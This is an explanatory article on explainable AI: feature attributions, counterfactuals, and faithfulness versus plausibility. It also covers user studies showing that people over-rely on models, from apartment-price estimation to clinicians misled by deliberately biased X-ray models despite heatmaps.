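# How explanations of machine-learning models serve decisions, teaching and accountability

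## What an explanation of a model is and who asks for one

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data, instead of having a programmer write the rule. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals to flag possible disease on scans, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The rule inside a large model may consist of millions of numbers, and even the engineers who built it cannot tell from those numbers why one application scored well and another badly. An explanation of a model is information a person receives about why the model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. Computer scientists develop methods for producing explanations, in a field called explainable AI. Psychologists, lawyers and designers study how people interpret them.

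People ask for explanations of a model for three main reasons. The first is to make a decision, as when a doctor or a loan officer must choose whether to follow a model's output. The second is to learn or to teach. A trainee may learn a task from a model that already does it well, and in machine teaching a researcher picks examples and explanations so that the learner acquires a known rule. People can also teach a model by giving it labels, reasons or corrections. These people are often crowd workers, whom an online platform pays for small tasks. The third reason is accountability, the duty of those who build or use a system to give reasons for its decisions and to face consequences if the reasons are not good enough. A disappointed applicant, a judge or an auditor may ask for an explanation for this reason.

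Human explanations have much the same uses. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several from the psychological literature: learning, checking what the explainer understands, correcting the explainer, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. Persuasion is the awkward one, because an explanation can persuade without being true.

### A loan model that anyone can follow

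Suppose a bank has fitted this score to its past loans and approves anyone who reaches 20:

Score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 20 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

An applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for three years. The score is 20 − 20 + 6 = 6, and the bank refuses the loan.

This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Short rule lists and small decision trees also qualify. A model's size matters as much as its form. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, point out that a weighted sum with a great many variables becomes hard to follow even though every weight is visible.

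If the bank used a large neural network instead, people could not follow the model directly, and the bank would need a separate method to explain it afterwards. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and the bank would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the reader does not know which ones. An explanation can also match the model's decisions but give the wrong reasons. If missed payments clustered in one postcode, a rule that cited the postcode could reproduce most of the bank's decisions, even though the score never uses the postcode.

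Rudin recommends using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, which is attractive only if they predict about as well as less interpretable ones. Rudin reports that the difference is usually small on tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more from reading the models, finding faults in the data and trying again. This evidence comes largely from Rudin's own research, and Rudin grants that deep learning has an advantage on images. The case for a readable formula seems strong for a loan decision with a handful of inputs, but nobody has a three-line formula for reading a chest scan.

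### Attributions, counterfactuals and examples

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the output. For a weighted sum, the obvious share is the feature's weight times its value, which here gives +20 for income, −20 for the missed payment and +6 for the address. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that these numbers implicitly compare the applicant with someone whose features are all zero. Someone with no income who has just moved in is an odd baseline. A more natural one is an average applicant, who has an income of 44,000, 0.2 missed payments and five years at the address, and scores 28.

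| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 44 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −20 | −16 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5 | 2 | −4 |

The shares account for the whole gap, since 28 − 2 − 16 − 4 = 6. Several standard methods likewise add one contribution per feature to a baseline prediction (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Income's contribution went from +20 to −2 because the baseline changed, while the model and the applicant stayed the same. Anyone who reads an attribution therefore needs to know which baseline it uses.

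Models with interactions need one more step. If the bank also took 10 points off anyone who had missed a payment and earned less than 42,000, our applicant would score −4. We can get from the average applicant to ours by changing one feature at a time, but the order affects which feature the extra 10 points are attributed to. If income changes first, the points come off only when the missed payment is added, so they are attributed to the missed payment. In the opposite order, they are attributed to income. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. With the average applicant as the baseline, this splits the 10 points evenly between the two features and gives −7, −21 and −4.

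For images, the usual attribution is a heatmap, which colours the regions that counted most towards the model's output. It doesn't show how the model used those regions. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute".

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. If the applicant had not missed a payment, they would have scored 26 and the bank would have approved the loan, though other changes would also have led to approval. This explanation is easy to understand, but nobody can undo a missed payment. A counterfactual is therefore different from recourse, which is what a person can realistically do to get a different decision.

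The bank could also answer with examples. It might show the applicant two earlier cases. One had an income of 41,000, no missed payments and three years at the address, and passed with a score of 26.5. The other had an income of 39,000, one missed payment and four years at the address, and failed with a score of 7.5. The applicant then has to work out why the results differed. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples like these are local explanations because they concern one decision, while the formula is a global explanation because it covers every applicant.

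### What people want when they ask why

Most designers of explanation methods have relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) instead surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew several findings from them about how people explain things to each other.

People ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but the answer depends on it. If our applicant means "why refused rather than approved?", the missed payment is a good reply. But suppose the applicant has in mind a neighbour who also missed one payment and has also lived there three years, but earns 70,000 and got the loan with a score of 21. Both missed a payment, so the answer is now income.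 The attributions in the table also compare the applicant with a foil, the average applicant, whom the person asking may never have thought about.

People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of very many, and they tend to pick the abnormal ones. For example, they attribute the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to faulty seals rather than to oxygen in the atmosphere, although both were necessary. They also like explanations with few causes, and Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people favoured a single disease over a combination of diseases even when the figures showed that the combination was more likely. People also find statistics alone unsatisfying. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be happy to hear that most students got the same mark.

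Finally, explanation is part of a conversation, and people fit what they say to what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller reports, participants read a police file about a school fight and explained the assault to someone else. They chose different causes depending on whether the listener already knew about the attacker or about the circumstances. Listeners, in turn, assume that whatever they hear is relevant. In another experiment, participants who learned how many hours a student worked each week made less extreme predictions of his grades when the experimenters added irrelevant facts about him. The effect disappeared when participants believed that the facts had been picked at random. A bank that lists thirty attributions when only two matter may therefore weaken the effect of those two.

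Nearly all of this research concerns people explaining everyday events to other people. Miller's argument that it should also apply to machines is reasonable but unproven. The research also applies better to some people who ask for explanations than to others.

A loan officer explaining a single refusal is close to Miller's typical case. The foil is obvious, time is short, a couple of causes are enough, and the officer may have follow-up questions. Contrasts also help a trainee, but selecting only a few causes is risky. A trainee who hears "missed payment" after one refusal may conclude that a missed payment sinks any application, yet a person with one missed payment, three years at the address and an income of 80,000 scores 26. Miller cites a related finding that people who explained categories to themselves while learning them did better on typical items and worse on exceptions. An auditor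 should distrust selection altogether, because a bank could choose to mention only harmless causes. Contrasts are still useful to an auditor who chooses the foil, but the auditor often also needs statistics that don't interest an applicant, such as refusal rates for different groups.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the officer tells the applicant that their income was too low. Banks do refuse people for that reason, and the applicant may well believe it. But raising the income to the average would lift the score only from 6 to 8, while removing the missed payment would lift it to 26. The officer's explanation is plausible (people find it convincing) but not faithful (it does not match what caused the model's output).

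In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real basis. In such a case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. The same problem affects the reasons that language models write for their own answers. A better test is erasure, and the income check above is a small version of it. This test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes.

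Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's calculation. Such a system might satisfy a decision-maker, but an auditor could learn nothing from it about how the model works.

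Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, by contrast, calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The loan case supports this stricter view. An explanation tuned to convince serves the bank, which gains if the applicant accepts the refusal, whereas the applicant gains from knowing the real reason.

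Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that a post-hoc explanation approximates the model and so is not fully faithful to it. Rudin concludes that high-stakes users should give up such explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs. They add that a model labelled "interpretable" has to pass the same tests. This warning matters most for neural networks with a supposedly readable part. There is little to test in the loan formula, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

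### Knowing the model and knowing the task

Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show whether the model is right. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might want to know. The task boundary is the true rule that divides right answers from wrong ones, here whether applicants would repay. The model boundary is the rule the model applies, here a score of 20. Model error is the set of cases where the two disagree. In their notation, the true rule is a function f, the model is a function g, and the error indicator z(x) equals 1 when f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise.

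These are different pieces of information. Suppose the bank receives our applicant's form in two towns. In the first, people with this record usually default. In the second, they usually repay, because a large local employer once paid wages late and many reliable people missed a payment that month. In both towns, the formula gives 6, the attributions are −2, −16 and −4, and the bank refuses. The refusal is correct in the first town and an error in the second, but nobody could discover this by studying the formula.

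According to Chen and colleagues, loan officers, judges and doctors mainly want to understand the task boundary. Loan applicants and defendants may care more about the model boundary and especially about model error, since an error gives them grounds for appeal. Developers look for errors to fix, and auditors check whether the model's rule and its errors comply with the law. Trainees, whom Chen and colleagues do not list, presumably want to understand the task boundary too.

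Their central argument is that an explanation informs a person about the task only when combined with what the person already knows. They reason that existing methods compute explanations from the model alone, so once a person can see the model's output, which is its best guess at the true answer, an explanation adds nothing about whether that guess is right. On this argument, a person with no knowledge of the task can do no better than follow the model every time. That rules out synergy, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone.

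Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding any human language. A highlight on the word "basketball" shows the alien that the model links this string to the sports category, but the alien cannot judge whether the link makes sense. A human reader can ask whether the highlighted feature is relevant and whether it affects the prediction in the right direction. The loan officer in the second town can do something similar. The attributions highlight the missed payment, the officer remembers the late wages, and together these suggest an error that neither would have revealed alone.

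The result applies only to single cases in which the person sees the model's output, so it does not rule out a trainee studying an accurate model's rule and later applying it without the model. It also assumes that the explanation contains nothing beyond the model, whereas a bank could add how often refusals based mainly on one missed payment have turned out to be mistaken. Real people also have background knowledge, so in practice the theorem is mostly a reason to ask what a particular user knows that the model does not.

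Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 crowd workers judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and an education level, along with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that supposedly counted most. For 106 participants, the experimenters replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", which kept them from using most of their prior knowledge. These participants agreed with the predictions 70.64% of the time, against 54.32% for the 136 who saw the real names. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but in the strict sense that means following a model's output when it is wrong. The experiment measured agreement with invented predictions, so it cannot show how many good decisions anyone lost. Half of the predictions also contradicted common beliefs about income, and only participants who saw the real names could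 object on that basis.

A second comparison, of the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, better isolates the explanation's effect. With the predictions held fixed, they agreed 90.71% of the time when the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age. So the explanation changed their rate of agreement by about seven points, depending on whether it fitted their existing beliefs. The researchers say that the experiment does not directly prove their theorems.

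### Explanation as work between people

In an organisation, several people hold the knowledge that makes an explanation useful. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport, about what interpretability meant in their jobs. They sorted the people involved into three roles: builders, who develop the models; breakers, who know the domain or the law and look for faults; and consumers, who use the outputs. Auditors count as breakers, and one person can fill more than one role.

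The interviewees often described cooperation between these roles. One builder said, "Interpretability is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". Builders met with business analysts before any model existed to ask which variables should matter and why. In heavily regulated industries, some builders worked with auditors to write a paper explaining each feature and why using it carried no legal risk. A data scientist in healthcare recalled doctors who wanted a prediction to come with the five things they always look at, not a ranking of 200 features. Several builders wanted explanations partly so that colleagues would trust their team.

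Most of the sample were people who build models. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees called themselves data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the researchers found participants through acquaintances and referrals. No auditors or loan applicants took part, so their needs are known only through the builders' accounts. One interviewee from the finance industry said that when a bank's model turns down a loan application, the sales representatives are often more curious about the reason than the customer is, because they want to grant more loans and are looking for an explanation that will help them turn the refusal into an approval.

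## Estimating apartment prices with a visible or a hidden model

If a bank replaced its neural network with a readable formula, its loan officers could see how the model reached every score. They might then use it better, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. They pre-registered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not change them to fit the results.

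The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. The simpler of its two versions was this formula:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

### The first experiment, step by step

The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people in the United States to five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two features or eight, with its formula either shown or hidden. Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its number of bedrooms, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature models to give the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the apartments. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented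 the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments, learning each one's actual price after estimating it. They then estimated twelve new ones without feedback. For each, people with a model first guessed what it would predict. They then saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. One apartment had one bathroom and 925 square feet, so anyone who could see the two-feature formula could work out $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000 before the model's prediction of $1 million appeared. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

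Ten of the twelve apartments had ordinary layouts, and the table gives the average results for them.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Visible, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
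| Hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overvalued them badly because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how small the apartment was.

### Predicting what the model will say

Researchers often test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. People who saw the two-feature formula did best by a wide margin, as the researchers had expected. But seeing the formula helped only when it was short. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than people who saw no formula and had only the ten practice apartments to learn from.

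Even the best group had an average error of $132,000. Anyone who did the sum would have come within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, so the error suggests that many people didn't do it. The test is also a limited measure of understanding, since a person can do the sum correctly without knowing when the formula will fail.

### Following the model on ordinary apartments

People with a model made much smaller errors than people without one. The model alone would have done better still, with an average error of about $178,000 on the ten ordinary apartments for the two-feature version, so participants would have gained by staying closer to it. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but they found no significant difference. Participants' estimates were $4,000 closer to the hidden model, and the reported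 statistics make a benefit of much more than $10,000 from the visible one unlikely.

This measure is rough. The model was more accurate than the participants on average, but it undervalued one of the ten ordinary apartments by about $560,000. A participant who sensibly departed from that estimate would have seemed to be ignoring good advice.

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, used a different measure called weight of advice. People gave a first estimate, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final estimate. The weight is the change in the estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature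 model. The comparison that the researchers had registered, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, again showed no significant difference. When the paper's appendix combines the groups, people gave more weight to the visible models (p = 0.001). In the same kind of analysis of the first experiment, however, people stayed slightly closer to the hidden models (p = 0.016). Visibility may therefore have a small effect on how closely people follow a model, but its direction seems to depend on the procedure.

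### Catching a large mistake

The researchers invented the most unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at $1.5 million. The two groups that saw a formula gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two groups with a hidden model gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million. The apartment has no true price, but $1.5 million is almost certainly too high for one so small. People who saw the formula corrected the model less, which is overreliance in the strict sense. The researchers had expected them to correct it more.

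The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The model predicted $1.1 million or $1.2 million, depending on the version. People without a model came closest to the true price, and people with a visible model made larger errors than people with a hidden one. But the evidence is less clear here, because the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far they moved from its prediction.

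A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were much the same, and people who saw a formula again corrected the model's estimate for the three-bathroom apartment less.

### Why seeing the formula might hide the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, each person's guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price themselves. People who could see the formula were more likely to have guessed about $1.5 million. People with a hidden model apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower number in front of them.

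The other explanation is information overload. People studying the model's weights may pay less attention to the apartment itself, and so may not notice that three bathrooms is unusual for a one-bedroom home.

The third experiment's results were consistent with both explanations. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model's predictions, so they had already looked at each apartment without distraction, and the number on their screen was their own first estimate. People who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model than people who did not.

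To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people and only the two-feature model. They removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, which also removed the anchor. They also showed half of the participants a message that flagged apartments with unusual layouts. Without the message, people who saw the formula valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million among people who didn't see it. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The pattern was similar for a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the message, the averages were $1.03 million for people who saw the formula and $0.92 million for those who didn't. With the message, they were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

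Anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation, since the gap remained without the guess. The case for overload is weaker than it first looks, because a message that points straight at the problem would probably help whatever the cause, even if the formula had simply made a high price look justified. Overload also implies that a mistake should be harder to notice with eight visible weights than with two, yet the number of features had no clear effect on how well people corrected the model. The researchers did not record where participants looked or what they were thinking. One unplanned analysis fits overload better, as it found that people with the visible eight-feature model were worst at predicting the model and least accurate on ordinary apartments.

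The paper's practical advice is to warn people about unusual cases, to ask for their own estimate before showing them the model, and to hide the formula until they ask for it. The fourth experiment directly supports the warning. The third supports asking first less directly, because it changed several parts of the procedure at once. The participants were lay people paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and an estate agent with money at stake might study an apartment more carefully.

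### Understanding, trust and good use need separate tests

If the researchers had only asked people to predict the model's output, they would have recommended the visible two-feature model. A questionnaire about trust would have supported the same choice, because in the first experiment people with that model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature model. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment. Tests of accuracy would have given little reason to prefer either model on ordinary apartments and would have favoured the hidden one on unusual apartments.

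These results differ for a good reason. People need to know only the model boundary to predict the output, but to catch a mistake they also need to know something about the task boundary, in this case what buyers would really pay for a third bathroom. Trust is an attitude towards the model, and people can hold it without knowing either boundary.

Later experiments in other settings have found similar gaps. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight ways of calculating Shapley attributions, the family that includes SHAP, for analysts doing high-stakes risk work. None made the analysts more accurate, but several made them significantly more confident. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues in which people's reported trust did not match how much they relied on the system. In a house-price task, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026)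 found that people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, much as the New York participants did.

Asking people to predict a model's output remains a common test of how well they understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used this test to study how much the accuracy of heatmaps matters. Participants saw heatmaps that overlapped to different degrees with the region that determined the model's answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) instead studied whether people choose to use a model at all. Some participants had to make a single decision, before forecasting bicycle rentals 20 times, about whether to use a model whose workings were either visible or hidden.

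### Data scientists with tools built for them

Lay people might struggle with a formula that a specialist would read easily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists and other machine-learning staff at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and lets people inspect each curve. The other five had SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees.

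The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people with high incomes, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but only one noticed that the data contained three different labels for federal employees. On average, participants identified about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

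One participant wrote of the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed a rule the model had learned, but the participant mistook that rule for a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a review of how business researchers use SHAP and a similar tool called LIME, defines misuse of these tools as this same mistake.

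Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence that the model was reasonable. Those with the additive model were more sceptical than those with SHAP, so a readable model did help people sense that something was wrong. But the scrambling made no significant difference to how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated its readiness above the midpoint. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand it at all.

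People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately, and those with more years of experience were also less willing to deploy the model. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and experience was only weakly linked to doubts about the model. Its correlation with confidence in the model was −0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. The survey had no group without charts, so its results don't establish how much of the overconfidence came from the tools.

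People with technical training do seem more receptive to formulas. When participants in *Comparables XAI* (2026) estimated values such as house prices, those who appreciated linear-regression factors tended to have more technical backgrounds, while less technical participants struggled with them. But people who find a formula clear don't necessarily question it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, a participant with only two months' experience of machine learning worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw the scrambled charts and reported no red flags.

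## Doctors diagnosing with a biased model and its heatmaps

Doctors reading a chest X-ray know their field, unlike the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, who were not experts on American incomes. Doctors therefore seem well placed to notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has counted on this in asking developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a review protects patients. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and randomly assigned 226 to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

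The participants judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have several of these or none. The diagnosis matters because doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids.

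### How the researchers biased the models

Medical models can pick up unintended biases. If many of the heart-failure patients in a hospital's data have pacemakers, a model can do well on those data by detecting pacemakers. Researchers call this a shortcut. An earlier paper by the same team, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), showed that neural networks could identify a patient's age, sex and body mass index from a single X-ray. The team then trained a network to detect heart failure on data in which the disease was correlated with being over 63, and tested it on patients among whom that correlation did not hold. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was only 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing.

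For the experiment with clinicians, the researchers deliberately built shortcuts into the models. The trial's registration, listed on trials.co as *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Another always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high likelihood of heart failure. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each participant encountered only one of these biases, and the standard model provided the predictions for the other two diseases.

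The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-ray. When the standard model correctly predicted pneumonia, the heatmap coloured a clinically relevant part of the lung. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that the team had trained to predict age and then presented as a detector of pneumonia. That model's heatmap coloured the bones, whose density falls with age, and not the lungs. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heatmap for the model with the weight bias highlighted body fat.

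The researchers meant these faults to be easy to see. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had expected participants to notice the faults and stop relying on the predictions.

### What the predictions did to the diagnoses

Each participant worked through nine cases, each with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and X-ray. The first two came without a model and provided the baseline. The next six came with a model that scored each of the three diseases from 0 to 100. Three of these used the standard model and three used a biased one, and participants weren't told which was which. In the ninth case, they received advice from an imaginary colleague. For every case, they judged separately whether each disease was present, and accuracy is the share of those judgments that were right.

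| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The standard model helped participants, and those who also saw heatmaps did slightly better. But the extra 1.5 points is small compared with the width of the intervals, so it is weak evidence that the heatmaps were useful.

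The biased models harmed diagnosis much more than the standard model helped it. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing a disease that the patient did not have, as expected from models designed to give false alarms. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This range includes slight harm and moderate benefit, so heatmaps may have had some effect, but they fell well short of what the researchers had hoped for. A clinician who recognised the fault and ignored the prediction could have returned to about 73%, but participants who saw the heatmaps stayed clearly below that.

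Whether such a model helps overall depends on how often its predictions are biased. Based on the averages in the table, predictions with heatmaps would improve accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of them were biased. Without heatmaps, the limit would be about a fifth. These figures are rough because the intervals are wide and the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. The biases tested were also extreme. A real model would probably combine a shortcut with genuine signs of disease, which might harm fewer patients but would be harder to spot on a heatmap.

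The participants answered a web survey, with no patient in front of them. Their median age was 34, and they were clinicians who treat patients, not the specialists who might be best at reading an annotated X-ray. Real consequences might make clinicians more careful, but they also have less time on a hospital ward. An editorial published with the study, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

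The study also tested only one generation of technology. The survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023, and the models produced scores and heatmaps from X-rays. Clinicians could not ask them follow-up questions, the way they can with current language models.

### Why the heatmaps did not warn the clinicians

The heatmaps came from a method called Grad-CAM. The later layers of an image network hold a set of coarse maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly it affects the score for a given disease, adds the maps together, and keeps only the regions that raise the score. It then stretches the result over the X-ray. Because this merges all the patterns into a single value for each region, a heatmap cannot show what the network detected there.

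As with Rudin's photograph of the husky, a heatmap can highlight the right place without showing what the model detected there. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that a doctor who recognises a highlighted kidney cannot know whether the model recognised it too. Likewise, if a patch on the lung is bright, the model could have detected an infection or a quirk of the X-ray machine.

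When a heatmap highlights the wrong area, the reader has more information but still has to work out what it means. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted had to think of bone density, connect it with age, and conclude that the model was scoring the patient's age instead of the lungs. Even then, one heatmap could not show that the model gave every patient over 80 a high score. Age is also a real risk factor for pneumonia, so a clinician who realised the model was using age might have found that reasonable. Someone who has seen few heatmaps cannot easily tell a serious fault from ordinary imprecision.

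To spot a biased model from its heatmaps, a doctor needs to know what a sound model would rely on. Many clinicians know where pneumonia appears on an X-ray, but that doesn't tell them how a network normally detects it. When heatmaps are used for teaching, by contrast, the model is reliable and the learner doesn't know where to look.

These heatmaps seem to have been broadly accurate about what the model relied on, and they should have looked implausible. Yet many clinicians followed the model's predictions instead of treating the heatmaps as a reason to doubt them.

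Jabbour and colleagues suggested several reasons, according to Healthcare Dive. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, and the clinicians may have needed more practice with heatmaps. An image may also be a poor way to describe what a model is doing, and text might work better. The experiment did not test any of these explanations. A fair test of the last would replace the heatmap highlighting the bones with a sentence such as "this score is high mainly because the patient is 84". That would remove most of the guesswork, although a clinician would still have to decide that age alone is not evidence of pneumonia.

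### Hiding the wrong predictions instead

If clinicians cannot recognise a bad prediction, a system could try not to show it. The same team (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The study again used cases of respiratory failure but did not examine explanations. Participants first treated three patients without a model. Then 125 of them saw all of the model's predictions for six more patients, and 134 saw a version that replaced doubtful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

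For diseases where the system had flagged the prediction as potentially harmful, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without a model, 50% when they saw the predictions, and 55% when the system withheld them. The 55% did not differ significantly from the 62%, but the kind of error changed. When predictions were withheld, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without a model, but unnecessary treatment returned to its original level.

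A missing prediction therefore seems to have influenced people too. Participants had to tick a box before continuing, confirming that the model might or might not classify the patient as having the condition. Some may still have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, and others may have thought first of the diseases whose scores they could see.

This was close to a best case for withholding predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the system hid every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong.

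Medical training seems to have offered some protection. Wrong predictions lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points, still a substantial drop, and lowered that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time, by 18 points. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, but it fits the idea that people who know the task better depend less on the model.

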